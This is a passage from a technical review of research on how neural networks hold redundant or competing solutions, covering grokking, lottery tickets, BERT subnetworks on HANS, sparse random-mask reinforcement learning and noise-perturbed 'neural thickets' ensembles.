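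To describe how the frequencies affect one another, Ding and colleagues first tried the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. These contain products of the signals, $x_i x_j$. They fit the data closely but had so many adjustable terms that predicted trajectories soon became unstable. A simpler linear equation worked better:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

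Here $x_i$ is the signal of frequency $i$. A negative $a_{ij}$ means frequency $i$ grows more slowly when frequency $j$ is strong, and a positive one means it grows faster. Both signs appeared, so some pairs seemed to compete and others to cooperate. Ding and colleagues fitted the equation only to the first 1,000 steps, because after that the gradient on the embeddings was negligible and weight decay caused most of the change.

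The surviving frequencies, though, work together in one solution rather than forming rival solutions. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency of a network, it could not do the task. With two, the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. One frequency is enough in theory, but no training run settled on one. Even when they removed all but one frequency from the initial embedding, training brought others back and ended with four. When they kept the two strongest, two were enough. Two networks that settled on different sets of frequencies would still give the same answer to every sum, so the choice of frequencies is a case of redundancy.

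Saying that the initial embedding "contains many solutions" also overstates what is in it. Ding and colleagues point out that when each number's embedding has more values than there are numbers to place, some fixed weighted sums of those values put the numbers in a perfect circle. Other weighted sums give every other arrangement of the 59 numbers, including useless ones. The information is therefore in the choice of weighted sum, just as it is in the choice of mask for a large random network.

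He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out the early competition mathematically for a network with one hidden layer. At initialization each hidden unit responds to a mixture of frequencies, and by the end it responds to just one. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Write $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ for the strength of frequency $k$ in a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and $D_k$ for how far the two are out of alignment. If all weights start out small, then approximately

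$$\frac{d\alpha_k}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha_k\beta_k\cos D_k \qquad\qquad \frac{d\beta_k}{dt} = p\,\alpha_k^2\cos D_k$$

where $p$ is the modulus. Only frequency $k$ appears in its own equations, so at this stage the frequencies do not affect one another at all. They race. With perfect alignment and $\alpha_k = \sqrt{2}\,\beta_k$, each $\beta_k$ grows in proportion to its own square. If one frequency starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first has reached 0.1 by the time the second reaches 0.017, and a twofold lead has become sixfold. The best-aligned and strongest frequency therefore wins the unit.

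Frequencies compete separately within each unit. In a network of 512 units that learned addition modulo 23, each of the 11 frequencies came to dominate some of the units. A single unit gives a noisy answer, but He and colleagues proved that the noise largely cancels when the network sums the outputs of many units with different frequencies and alignments. The random initialization thus selects which part of the calculation each unit performs, but none of these parts solves the task alone.

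### Tickets taken after grokking

If the generalizing solution occupies its own part of the network, a pruning mask might isolate it. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained networks to add modulo 67 until they generalized, deleted the 60% of weights closest to zero, and reset the rest to their starting values. They call the result a grokked ticket. When they trained it, the long delay between fitting the training sums and generalizing to new ones nearly disappeared. Grokked tickets also shortened the delay in a transformer, on sparse parity and on MNIST.

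Whether a ticket fully generalized depended on when its mask was taken. Masks from before epoch 25,000, when the dense network had not fully generalized, gave tickets that never did. Their accuracy corresponded to the dense network's accuracy when the mask was taken. This fits the finding of Evci and colleagues that tickets relearn the solution they came from.

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether smaller weights or sparsity alone could explain why grokked tickets generalize sooner than dense networks. Grokked tickets have smaller total weights, so they scaled down a dense network's starting weights to match, using two different measures of size. Both versions generalized much later than the ticket. They also pruned the untrained network to the ticket's sparsity with SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and random deletion. All of these networks did worse than the dense one, so the ticket's advantage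 came from its pattern of connections.

They also started from a network that had memorized the training sums but not yet generalized, and compared three ways of continuing. The table shows accuracy on new sums:

| How training continued | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Edge-popup, weights frozen | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
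| Edge-popup and weight training with weight decay | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

In the second row, deleting connections was enough to turn a memorizing network into one that mostly generalizes. But as with random networks, the search for the mask may have created the general solution, so this result does not show that the memorizing network already contained it.

In the last experiment, a ticket with 81% of its weights deleted generalized fully without weight decay. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that weight decay matters because it helps training find the right connections, and that it becomes unnecessary once a mask supplies them.

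### What moves weight between the rivals

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses the size of the weights to explain why further training can change a network's solution after it has memorized its training set. Even when the network makes no training errors, the usual classification loss never quite reaches zero. With two classes, a correct answer whose score leads by 5 points has a loss of 0.0067, and one that leads by 10 has a loss of 0.000045. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising the scores of correct answers, which takes larger weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights.

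A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores. Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. They propose that grokking occurs when a generalizing circuit is more efficient than a memorizing one but slower to learn. The memorizing circuit forms first. As the generalizing circuit grows, the network can rely on it more and produce the same scores with smaller weights.

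They tested the logic in a simulation with the same form as the $0.7\,g_1 + 0.3\,g_2$ example in the first section. The score for each answer was $w_G\,o_G + w_M\,o_M$, where $o_G$ and $o_M$ are the fixed outputs of a generalizing and a memorizing lookup table. Gradient descent adjusted only the shares, $w_G$ and $w_M$. Each share was the product of two numbers, so the gradient on each number depended on the size of the other, and a share that began with small numbers grew slowly. The simulation grokked when the generalizing table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When that table was less efficient, the simulation never generalized, and when both tables were learned equally fast, generalization was not delayed.

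Suppose that each solution's score is proportional to the size of its weights, and that memorizing takes weights twice as large for the same score. Let $w_G$ and $w_M$ be the scores from the generalizing and memorizing solutions. The smallest sum of squared weights that gives a total score of 1 is then the minimum of $w_G^2 + 4w_M^2$ subject to $w_G + w_M = 1$, which occurs at $w_G = 0.8$ and $w_M = 0.2$. In a network with two layers, doubling all the weights quadruples the score. The sum to minimize becomes $w_G + 4w_M$, and at its minimum the generalizing solution produces the whole score. Varma and colleagues proved that both outcomes can occur in their simulation, depending on how scores grow with the weights.

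The account led Varma and colleagues to predict two effects that nobody had reported. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so it should need larger weights as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit should not. Measurements on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113 confirmed both points. Below some critical training set size, memorizing should then be more efficient. When they took a network that had grokked and continued training it on a small enough subset of the data, its accuracy on new sums collapsed, which they call "ungrokking". The collapse began at the same subset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay.

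Near the critical training-set size, the two circuits should be evenly matched, and a network might keep both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks in this range, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums, 83% in one case. These are the best candidates in this literature for networks that keep both circuits. The evidence is indirect, though, because a weak or incomplete generalizing circuit would also give middling accuracy.

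### Comparison with a Bayesian prior

As in the lamp example, a Bayesian mixture does not shift weight between hypotheses that predict the data equally well, and seeing the same examples again adds no evidence. In grokking, the balance between solutions reverses while the data stay the same, so predictive success on the training data cannot be the cause. The training loss falls a little further, but only because the more efficient solution can produce larger scores.

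Weight decay resembles a prior, since a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior centered on zero. But a prior fixes each solution's share before the first observation, while the penalty acts gradually at every training step. The network reaches the solution the penalty disfavors first, because that solution forms faster, and the penalty then gradually acts against it.

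A mixture would also have a critical amount of data. Suppose a memorizing hypothesis guesses at random on unseen sums modulo 113, so it gives each correct answer a probability of 1/113. A generalizing hypothesis that starts with a weight of one in $10^{100}$ overtakes it after 49 examples. So the solution that a network ends up with may depend on the size of the training set much as it would in a mixture. But the network reaches that solution quite differently, since a mixture would not need thousands of passes over the same examples. A mixture also would not ungrok, because the generalizing hypothesis has made no mistakes and repeating some of the old examples would not count against it.

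Other results also show that the outcome of training can differ from the result of weighing hypotheses. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes generalizing weight settings as both accessible and statistically favored, yet ordinary training stays among the memorizing ones for a long time, a delay that an average over all weight settings would not have. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that the learning rate can determine whether a network generalizes or memorizes. Networks trained on a fifth of the possible sums in addition modulo 127 generalized at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, and memorized at 0.005.

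Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested when in training a network's final solution becomes fixed. They raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs at a time, at thousands of points in the period when the network had fit its training data but still performed at chance on new inputs. Early changes had no consistent effect on when the network generalized, but could lead it to a solution separated from the original by an error barrier. Later in this period, more weight decay consistently made the network generalize sooner, but the barrier had almost disappeared. By that stage, weight decay mostly affected how soon the network reached a solution and had little effect on which one. This pattern held on three tasks, including a version of sparse parity, though on modular addition the barriers were low much earlier.

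### Whether there are always two rivals

Efficiency cannot fully explain grokking, because some networks grok without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalized on modular arithmetic while their weights kept growing, and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that networks that grok without weight decay also concentrate on a few frequencies. Varma and colleagues knew of earlier cases and call their account incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

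Total weight size predicts grokking well when weight decay is on. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks trained at several learning rates across a tenfold range all grokked at a weight size of about 49, although the time they took varied sevenfold. This does not contradict the control of Minegishi and colleagues, who matched weight size at the start of training. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) obtained grokking with penalties that favor sparse or low-rank weights, so the penalty need not favor small weights in particular.

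A delayed jump in accuracy is not enough to show that one complete solution replaced another. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studied a linear network on a noisy task where memorizing the training sample is impossible. The network's test error still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, as is typical of grokking. During the plateau, the network had learned only one of two patterns in the data, and the error dropped when it learned the second.

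He and colleagues also found some continuity between the phases in modular addition. While their network was memorizing, the frequencies that would later dominate each unit were already growing, mixed with others. Weight decay then removed the other frequencies. The memorizing solution was a noisy early form of the general one, and a researcher could not have removed either without damaging the other. The separate groups of units in sparse parity come closer to passing the fourth test.

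### How far the toy tasks generalize

Small algorithmic tasks fit an explanation based on two competing circuits unusually well because each task has an exact rule. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation depends on there being no circuits of intermediate quality between memorizing and generalizing. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect its many circuits to differ widely in learning speed and efficiency, with no single sharp transition.

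Even on toy tasks, a long plateau followed by one sharp rise in accuracy can be uncommon. Lin and Wang screened for this pattern, and only 24 of 508 sparse parity runs met their criteria. On a simpler task, judging whether two numbers are both odd or both even, 105 of 1,000 runs did. Networks trained on addition modulo 67 grokked consistently without screening.

Grokking may not produce a new solution on tasks closer to ordinary language use. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compared transformers that had grokked with ones that had not, on problems that require combining stored facts. Both groups followed the same reasoning paths, and grokking mainly brought memorized facts into circuits that were already there. Researchers have looked for competing subnetworks more directly inside a language model, a fine-tuned version of BERT.

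## Subnetworks of one fine-tuned language model that generalize differently

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, tested whether the competition account of grokking also fits a language model already trained on a large body of text. They took a version of BERT with about 125 million weights and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a narrower task. One copy learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the MNLI dataset. A second copy learned to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, using the QQP dataset.

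In both tasks, a model can do well on ordinary test data by mostly checking whether the two sentences share their words. The HANS test set contains sentence pairs for which this shortcut fails. "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the actor ran. A model that uses only the shortcut answers yes to all such pairs and scores zero. The PAWS test set contains similar pairs of questions, such as "Is a contagious yawn also fake?" and "Is a fake yawn also contagious?"

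As in grokking, accuracy on MNLI leveled off early, while accuracy on HANS began to rise much later. The final model scored 83.3% on MNLI and 86.7% on sentences with subject and object swapped, but only 33.0% on the "if" sentences.

### Twelve subnetworks from one model

Bhaskar and colleagues froze the fine-tuned weights and trained a mask with one entry for each of BERT's 144 attention heads and each of its 12 feed-forward layers, the blocks that process each word separately. When the mask removed a head, they replaced its output with its average over the training data. They trained the mask to keep the subnetwork's answers on the task close to the full model's and to bring the share of removed parts close to a target. They repeated this with 12 random seeds for each target. No run removed a feed-forward layer, so the subnetworks differ only in their heads.

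All 12 subnetworks, each with half of the parts removed, scored within 3 points of the full model on MNLI. On the "if" sentences, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, so the best and worst must have answered at least 46% of those sentences differently. The subnetworks also had different strengths. One scored 50.2% on the "if" sentences and 19.5% on the swapped ones, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%. The first beat the full model on the "if" sentences, but both scored far below it on the swapped ones.

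With 70% removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but got almost every HANS pair wrong. The pattern was the same on the question task, although even the full model scored only 14.8% on the PAWS pairs.

This case passes the first test more clearly than the winning tickets did, because subnetworks of one trained model do about equally well on ordinary data but make very different predictions on other data.

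### What competition predicts

Bhaskar and colleagues took two predictions from Merrill and colleagues' work on sparse parity. First, if a network holds separate algorithms and one comes to dominate, their subnetworks should use different parts of the network. Second, the network's effective size should fall when it starts to generalize, as it did on sparse parity. Effective size here means the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given test is within 3 points of the full model's.

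Neither prediction held. Nine heads appeared in all 24 MNLI subnetworks, including those that failed HANS completely. Twelve random masks at 70% sparsity would have fewer than 0.0001 heads in common on average. The same nine heads also appeared in subnetworks cut from the model just before it began to generalize. The effective size on HANS rose sharply as accuracy on it improved, while the effective size on MNLI stayed about the same.

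Some of that rise comes from the definition. A small subnetwork that uses the shortcut scores near zero on HANS, so it easily matches a model that also scores near zero. Even so, BERT needed more heads to generalize than to use the shortcut, the reverse of the sparse parity result.

Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend mostly to words that occur in both sentences, and others attend to the neighboring word or to the marker that separates the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that these heads compute simple features early in training, and that the model learns to generalize by adding heads that use those features.

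### One solution built in layers

If the core were a rival solution that relied on the shortcut, removing it should leave the generalizing solution intact or even improve it. Bhaskar and colleagues removed core heads from the full model to find out. This table shows some of the results:

| Heads removed | MNLI | Swapped subject and object | "If" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
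| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |
| Three core heads from layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

Removing one core head cut accuracy on the swapped sentences almost in half but barely changed accuracy on MNLI. Removing three lowered accuracy on the swapped sentences by 83 points, more than the 76-point sum of their separate losses. On the "if" sentences, the joint loss was smaller than the sum. Some core heads seem to support the shortcut, since removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" sentences by 8 points. But the heads that compare words across the two sentences are among the most important for generalization.

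So the generalizing solution fails the fourth test, because removing the core breaks it. The shortcut does not depend on the added heads, since the sparsest subnetworks lose those heads and keep the shortcut. The network in the first section has the same one-way dependence, because it builds $x^2$ from its result for $x$.

One solution with this structure can yield many subnetworks that generalize differently, even if the network holds no competing solutions. Suppose a program answers yes when two sentences share their words, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Keeping or deleting each exception in this one program gives $2^{10}$, or 1,024, versions, which agree on most ordinary pairs and differ on the unusual ones. In BERT, the subnetworks with half of the parts removed seem to keep different sets of the added heads, so each handles different exceptions.

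The label "heuristic core" may be too strong. With the three heads removed, the model answered yes to nearly all the swapped pairs, so it still used the shortcut and must have computed it somewhere else, perhaps in the feed-forward layers. The ablations show that generalization depends on these heads, but they don't show that the shortcut depends on them.

Bhaskar and colleagues found the same pattern in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, where all the subnetworks shared 11 heads. GPT-2 fits the pattern less well. Its subnetworks also shared heads, but the sparser ones did better on the "if" sentences on average (33.9% against 26.9%). Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more weights might generalize differently.

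### Whether pruning creates the subnetworks

Choosing a mask is a form of training, so a search for subnetworks might create the solutions it finds. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that pruning a large enough random transformer can approximate any smaller one. Bhaskar and colleagues cite this work as a reason to remove whole heads and layers. Their mask involves 156 yes-or-no choices, while a mask over individual weights would involve more than 100 million.

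They also trained the masks to copy the full model on the fine-tuning task, without using HANS, so the search did not aim for the spread in HANS scores. The shortcut is also real, because the full model showed the same behavior early in fine-tuning.

The evidence is weaker for the subnetworks that generalize partly. No one has shown that the full model ever behaved like any of them, and removing heads may have made it worse at handling some exceptions. The comparison with random masks does not settle this, since masks trained to copy the same model should overlap more than random masks. Bhaskar and colleagues did not run their search on an untrained network, a control that *Break It Down* (2023) used in a study of subnetworks for parts of a task.

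Attention patterns are also weak evidence of what a head computes. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict sequences of balanced brackets and found that networks with high accuracy had very different attention patterns from one another. They also proved that one layer's attention pattern can be almost random without changing what the network does.

### Two rules in a small transformer

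Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, ran the missing control and reached a conclusion closer to the idea that one network holds competing solutions. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main verb's auxiliary to the front gives the right question. The two rules give different questions for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", and the models were never trained to turn this kind of sentence into a question.

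They froze each network and trained two masks over its 48 heads. They trained one on 100 of the sentences that separate the rules, and the other to do well on the training data but badly on those same 100 sentences. In a network that followed the main-verb rule only 30% of the time, the first mask produced a subnetwork that followed it 100% of the time, and the second produced one that never did. Both kinds of subnetwork could be found for most of training, even as the full network moved toward the main-verb rule.

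Neither mask worked on networks with random weights, so the masks do not build the rules from nothing. But a trained network has already learned to recognize auxiliaries and verbs, and a mask might combine those features into a rule that the network was not using. To test for this, Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fit only the main-verb rule. They could then no longer find the first-auxiliary subnetwork, even after trying 128 settings of the search. When the added examples fit only the first-auxiliary rule, they could not find the main-verb subnetwork. So the subnetworks depend on which rules fit the training data, and not only on what a mask can make.

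This is better evidence of coexistence than the BERT study provides. It still does not show that the two rules use separate heads, since two masks that produce opposite behavior may keep many of the same heads. The searches also don't measure how much each rule contributes to the full network's output. In networks with only one head per layer, neither search succeeded on average.

Ahuja and colleagues also wrote grammars for each kind of rule and used Bayesian inference to calculate which was more probable given the training data, with a prior that favored simpler grammars. Transformers tended to generalize according to the more probable grammar, including in a case where that was the grammar based on word order. The calculation helps predict which rule a network will end up following, but the researchers did it outside the network, so it doesn't show that the network itself compares the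 rules.

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese and tested it on sentences with phrases in new positions. The full model translated 47.0% of them correctly, and a subnetwork translated 91.4%. When they erased information about grammar from the subnetwork, it kept some of its accuracy. This remaining accuracy appeared early in training and stayed about the same after epoch 200, while the part that used grammar kept improving. The objection about pruning applies more strongly to the 91.4% result, because the mask covered individual weights and was trained on other sentences of the same new type.

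Networks do not always build their general solution on the early shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), every small transformer trained on strongly imbalanced data formed the shortcut's attention pattern early, but the pattern faded in a network that later generalized. The study describes the robust solution as displacing the shortcut, as in the toy tasks that grok.

### Searches in other language models

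Later studies have looked at whether subnetworks of pretrained models share parts, but mostly for subnetworks that perform the same behavior. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 identifies which of two named people in a sentence receives something. They masked the connections between the model's parts and added a penalty for reusing connections from earlier searches. Two of the resulting subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96 connections, and both gave the right name every time.

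Chen and colleagues argue that such subnetworks are all active when the model runs normally. Their figures suggest that the two subnetworks are not independent. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, but the remaining model picks the right name only 46.2% of the time, about chance. They designed the search to favor subnetworks whose removal has this effect. A subnetwork that works alone but fails when the rest of the model is still running does not pass the fourth test.

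The subnetworks found in twenty searches with the penalty also shared a core of 11 connections, and a subnetwork of only those 11 chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues deny that this core is essential, because they found working subnetworks without its three most important connections when they treated two sentence patterns as separate tasks. For the whole task, though, removing any two of those three from the full model lowered its accuracy from 100% to about 31%.

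How much the subnetworks overlap depends partly on the search objective. With another pruning method, the least similar pair shared 34% of their connections when the objective was to reproduce the full model's output probabilities, but 6% when it was only to get the right answer. Bhaskar and colleagues used the first objective, which may have enlarged the core they found. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) also found highly consistent heads across five searches on the naming task, in a version of Llama with about a billion weights.

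Two solutions that share attention heads may still use different algorithms. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, located the heads and feed-forward layers that matter for six tasks in models with 2 to 4 billion weights. With one of their two methods, removing the parts found for a different task hurt performance almost as much as removing a task's own parts (the average difference was 0.7 points). The parts common to all tasks in one Llama model were mostly feed-forward layers, plus a few heads with general roles. Individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but they varied from one example to the next. Two solutions could therefore use different signals inside the same head, and masks over whole heads would not detect this.

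Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 subnetworks from five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights. All 75 were for one task, copying the word that followed the same words earlier in the text. Searches that used rare words found different subnetworks from searches that used common ones. But connections that appeared only in the subnetwork for one group of words helped with the other groups almost as much as with their own. In the four larger models, the connections common to most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the subnetworks' accuracy. The searches therefore found redundant versions of one mechanism.

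As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an earlier word when the prompt contained one cue and to answer from a memorized list when it contained another. By removing parts of six networks, they showed directly that the two rules relied on different components, and they also found this difference with the subnetwork search. A network can therefore hold two separable algorithms, but this training required both, and the cue determined which one applied.

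## Random parameter subsets and perturbations in pretrained language models

The subnetwork searches in BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia switched off parts of a trained model. Two groups of researchers in 2026 kept every part running and changed weights instead. One group trained a random 1% of a language model's weights and found that almost any 1% worked. The other added random noise to all the weights and found that many of the noisy copies beat the original on some task. Both groups describe pretrained models as rich in solutions, but the first means sets of weights worth training and the second means slightly different models.

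### Training a random 1% of the weights

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve a language model's reasoning after pretraining. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the correct answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

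Earlier researchers had found that this kind of training changes only 5% to 30% of the weights much. Adewuyi and colleagues instead chose the weights in advance, at random. They picked 1% of the entries in each weight matrix and trained only those. If $\theta_0$ is the list of pretrained weights, $\Delta$ the change that training makes and $m$ the mask, the trained model is

$$f(x;\ \theta_0 + m \odot \Delta)$$

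The weights outside the mask keep their pretrained values and take part in every calculation, whereas in a winning ticket they are set to zero. The mask only selects which weights to train. Adewuyi and colleagues call the chosen weights "sparse subnetworks", but these never run without the rest of the model, so the experiment does not show that 1% of the weights can solve a math problem on their own.

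The experiments used three Qwen2.5 models, two with about 0.5 billion weights and one with 1.5 billion. The tasks were grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and sorting lists of names. A separate copy of the model was trained with each of 20 random masks. The paper counts all 20 as successes, although it also states that "nearly all" of the masks matched or beat full training.

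The masks all worked, although they hardly overlapped. In the smaller models, each mask contained about 4.9 million weights, and two masks shared about 49,000. Dividing the shared weights by all the weights in the two masks combined gives an overlap of 0.005. This is the overlap expected by chance, because the researchers drew the masks at random, so the informative finding is that they all worked. The masks that Grosse and Backes found by pruning image classifiers also overlapped at about the chance level, but that was a result of their experiment, not part of its design.

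Adewuyi and colleagues then trained fewer weights, with five masks at each level. Accuracy stayed close to that of full training down to 0.05% of the weights, about 250,000 in the smaller models. It dropped sharply at 0.01% and collapsed below that. Training was also more likely to fail outright with random masks than with all the weights. At the 1% level, training a random subset worked better than training only the first or last layer.

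Adewuyi, in *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*, describes how the researchers first chose the 1% by estimating how much each weight matters to the output, then tried random masks as a baseline, so the finding that any mask would work was unplanned. For ordinary fine-tuning, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, also propose training a small random share of the weights, as a way to adapt large models with fewer resources.

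### Different weights, the same change

A small example shows how training unrelated subsets of weights can solve the same task. Suppose a network computes $(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_6)\,x$ and the task requires the sum of the weights to rise by 0.6. Training all six weights can raise each by 0.1. Training only $w_1$ and $w_2$ can raise each by 0.3, and so can training only $w_5$ and $w_6$. All three solutions compute the same function, although the last two have no trained weight in common.

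If only a third of the weights are trained, each one has to move three times as far. The learning rates in the experiment are consistent with this. Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 to train all the weights, a hundred times that to train 1% of them, and a thousand times that to train 0.1%. In the earlier experiment, the weights Adewuyi had chosen for their importance trained at only five times the usual rate, as we would expect if each of them has more influence on the output.

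The explanation in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* is a more general version of this example. Each step of the reinforcement learning changes the model's output probabilities only a little. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, the size of the change in the probabilities (their KL divergence) is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how strongly the output responds to moving the weights in each direction. Adewuyi and colleagues assume that the output responds strongly to only $r$ directions, where $r$ is far smaller than the number of weights, and that each of these directions is spread thinly over many weights. In the six-weight example, $r$ is 1, and the direction is spread equally over all six weights. Under these assumptions, they argue, training a random subset of the weights can produce nearly any useful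 change that full training could, if the subset has sufficiently more than $r$ weights.

To estimate $r$, they saved the gradient at each of 150 training steps for one of the smaller models on the sorting task. About 44 directions accounted for most of the variation. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the gradients come from one model and one task. Also, 150 gradients span at most 150 directions, so the estimate had to be tiny compared with 490 million weights.

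The estimate also does not explain where training breaks down. The researchers say the number of weights required should grow in proportion to $r \log r$, which is about 170 when $r$ is 44. The theory leaves out a constant factor, but training began to fail at about 49,000 weights. One step of the proof is also wrong as written. It uses the average strength of the remaining directions as an upper bound on the strongest, which holds only if they are all equally strong. A weaker bound might repair the proof.

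The experiment is good evidence for redundancy even if the details of the theory change. Many different choices of weights lead to models that do equally well, most likely because they change the model's behavior in much the same way. Adewuyi and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the 20 trained models could still get different questions wrong. Comparing the models' answers would settle this. If models with different masks disagree no more often than models that share a mask but see the examples in a different order, then the choice of mask does not affect the solution.

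If the trained models did disagree more, that would be multiplicity across runs, since each mask had its own training run and final model. Before training, the 20 masks are just 20 ways of labeling the weights of one network, and the labels don't change its answers.

### Noisy copies that do better

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, changed the weights without any training. They took a pretrained model with weights $\theta$, added a small random number to every weight, and tested the resulting copy. They define the solution density as the chance that a noisy copy beats the original's score $s$ by at least a margin $c$:

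$$\delta(c) = P\big[\,s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + c\,\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.005. If the original scores 80% and 150 of 1,000 copies score at least 85%, the density at a margin of 5 points is 15%.

The share of noisy copies that matched the original model rose with model size. On GSM8K, it was 0 of 500 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights and 64% for a 32-billion-weight model. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Gan and Isola call the neighborhood of a large model a thicket, and compare searching around a small or untrained model to looking for a "needle in a haystack."

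The 60% and 64% should be read with caution, because a copy would match or beat the original about half the time by luck if noise made only tiny changes. Part of the rise therefore comes from large models tolerating noise better. But Gan and Isola found the same trend when they required a gain of several points, which tolerance alone would not produce.

They also asked whether the better copies were better at everything. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, story order and chemistry, and calculated the correlation $C_{jk}$ between the rankings for each pair of tasks. With $M$ tasks, their measure of diversity is

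$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} C_{jk}$$

Gan and Isola measure how much the rankings of noisy copies of a model differ between tasks. The measure is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, so Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists, and that the noise that helps most on one task tends to hurt on others. However, the rankings would also be unrelated if the differences in score were mostly due to chance on a limited set of questions, so the measure needs support from tests on new questions.

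Gan and Isola made 5,000 such copies, tested each on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each new question. They call the method RandOpt. On Countdown, it raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 64.8% to 85.0%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 68.5% with the same amount of training computation. The comparison gives RandOpt an advantage because it runs 50 models on every question. Models trained by the standard methods reached about 79% in a similar test when they also voted over many answers.

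Some of the gains were also only improvements in formatting. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy rose to 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions that it had gotten wrong.

The method depends on pretraining, since it scored close to zero on networks with untrained weights. Gan and Isola reproduced the difference in a tiny model that continues curves. Before training, noise had little effect on the curves it drew. After training on a mixture of curves such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, noisy copies continued the same short stretch of curve in many different ways, some of them correct. After training on straight lines alone, the copies were all alike. The different functions near the trained model therefore reflect the variety in its training data, not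 solutions already present at initialization.

### Getting the same gain without changing the weights

In a summary of the research for general readers, Gan and Isola compare a large model to "a large team of hidden specialists". In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gains require specialists. They reproduced the large gains, then simplified the method step by step. On Countdown, adding noise to just one component of the first layer block recovered at least 85% of the improvement.

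Dufour and colleagues next left the weights unchanged and altered only the output. A language model gives every possible next word a score and, in this experiment, writes the word with the highest score. They gave each ensemble member its own list of random numbers, one for each word, and added that same list to the scores at every step of every question. Suppose the model gives "3" a probability of 0.5 and "4" a probability of 0.4. A member that adds 0.3 only to the score of "4" multiplies its probability by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, before rescaling. This raises it to 0.54, so the member writes "4". As before, they selected the best 50 members on 200 examples and took a vote among them.

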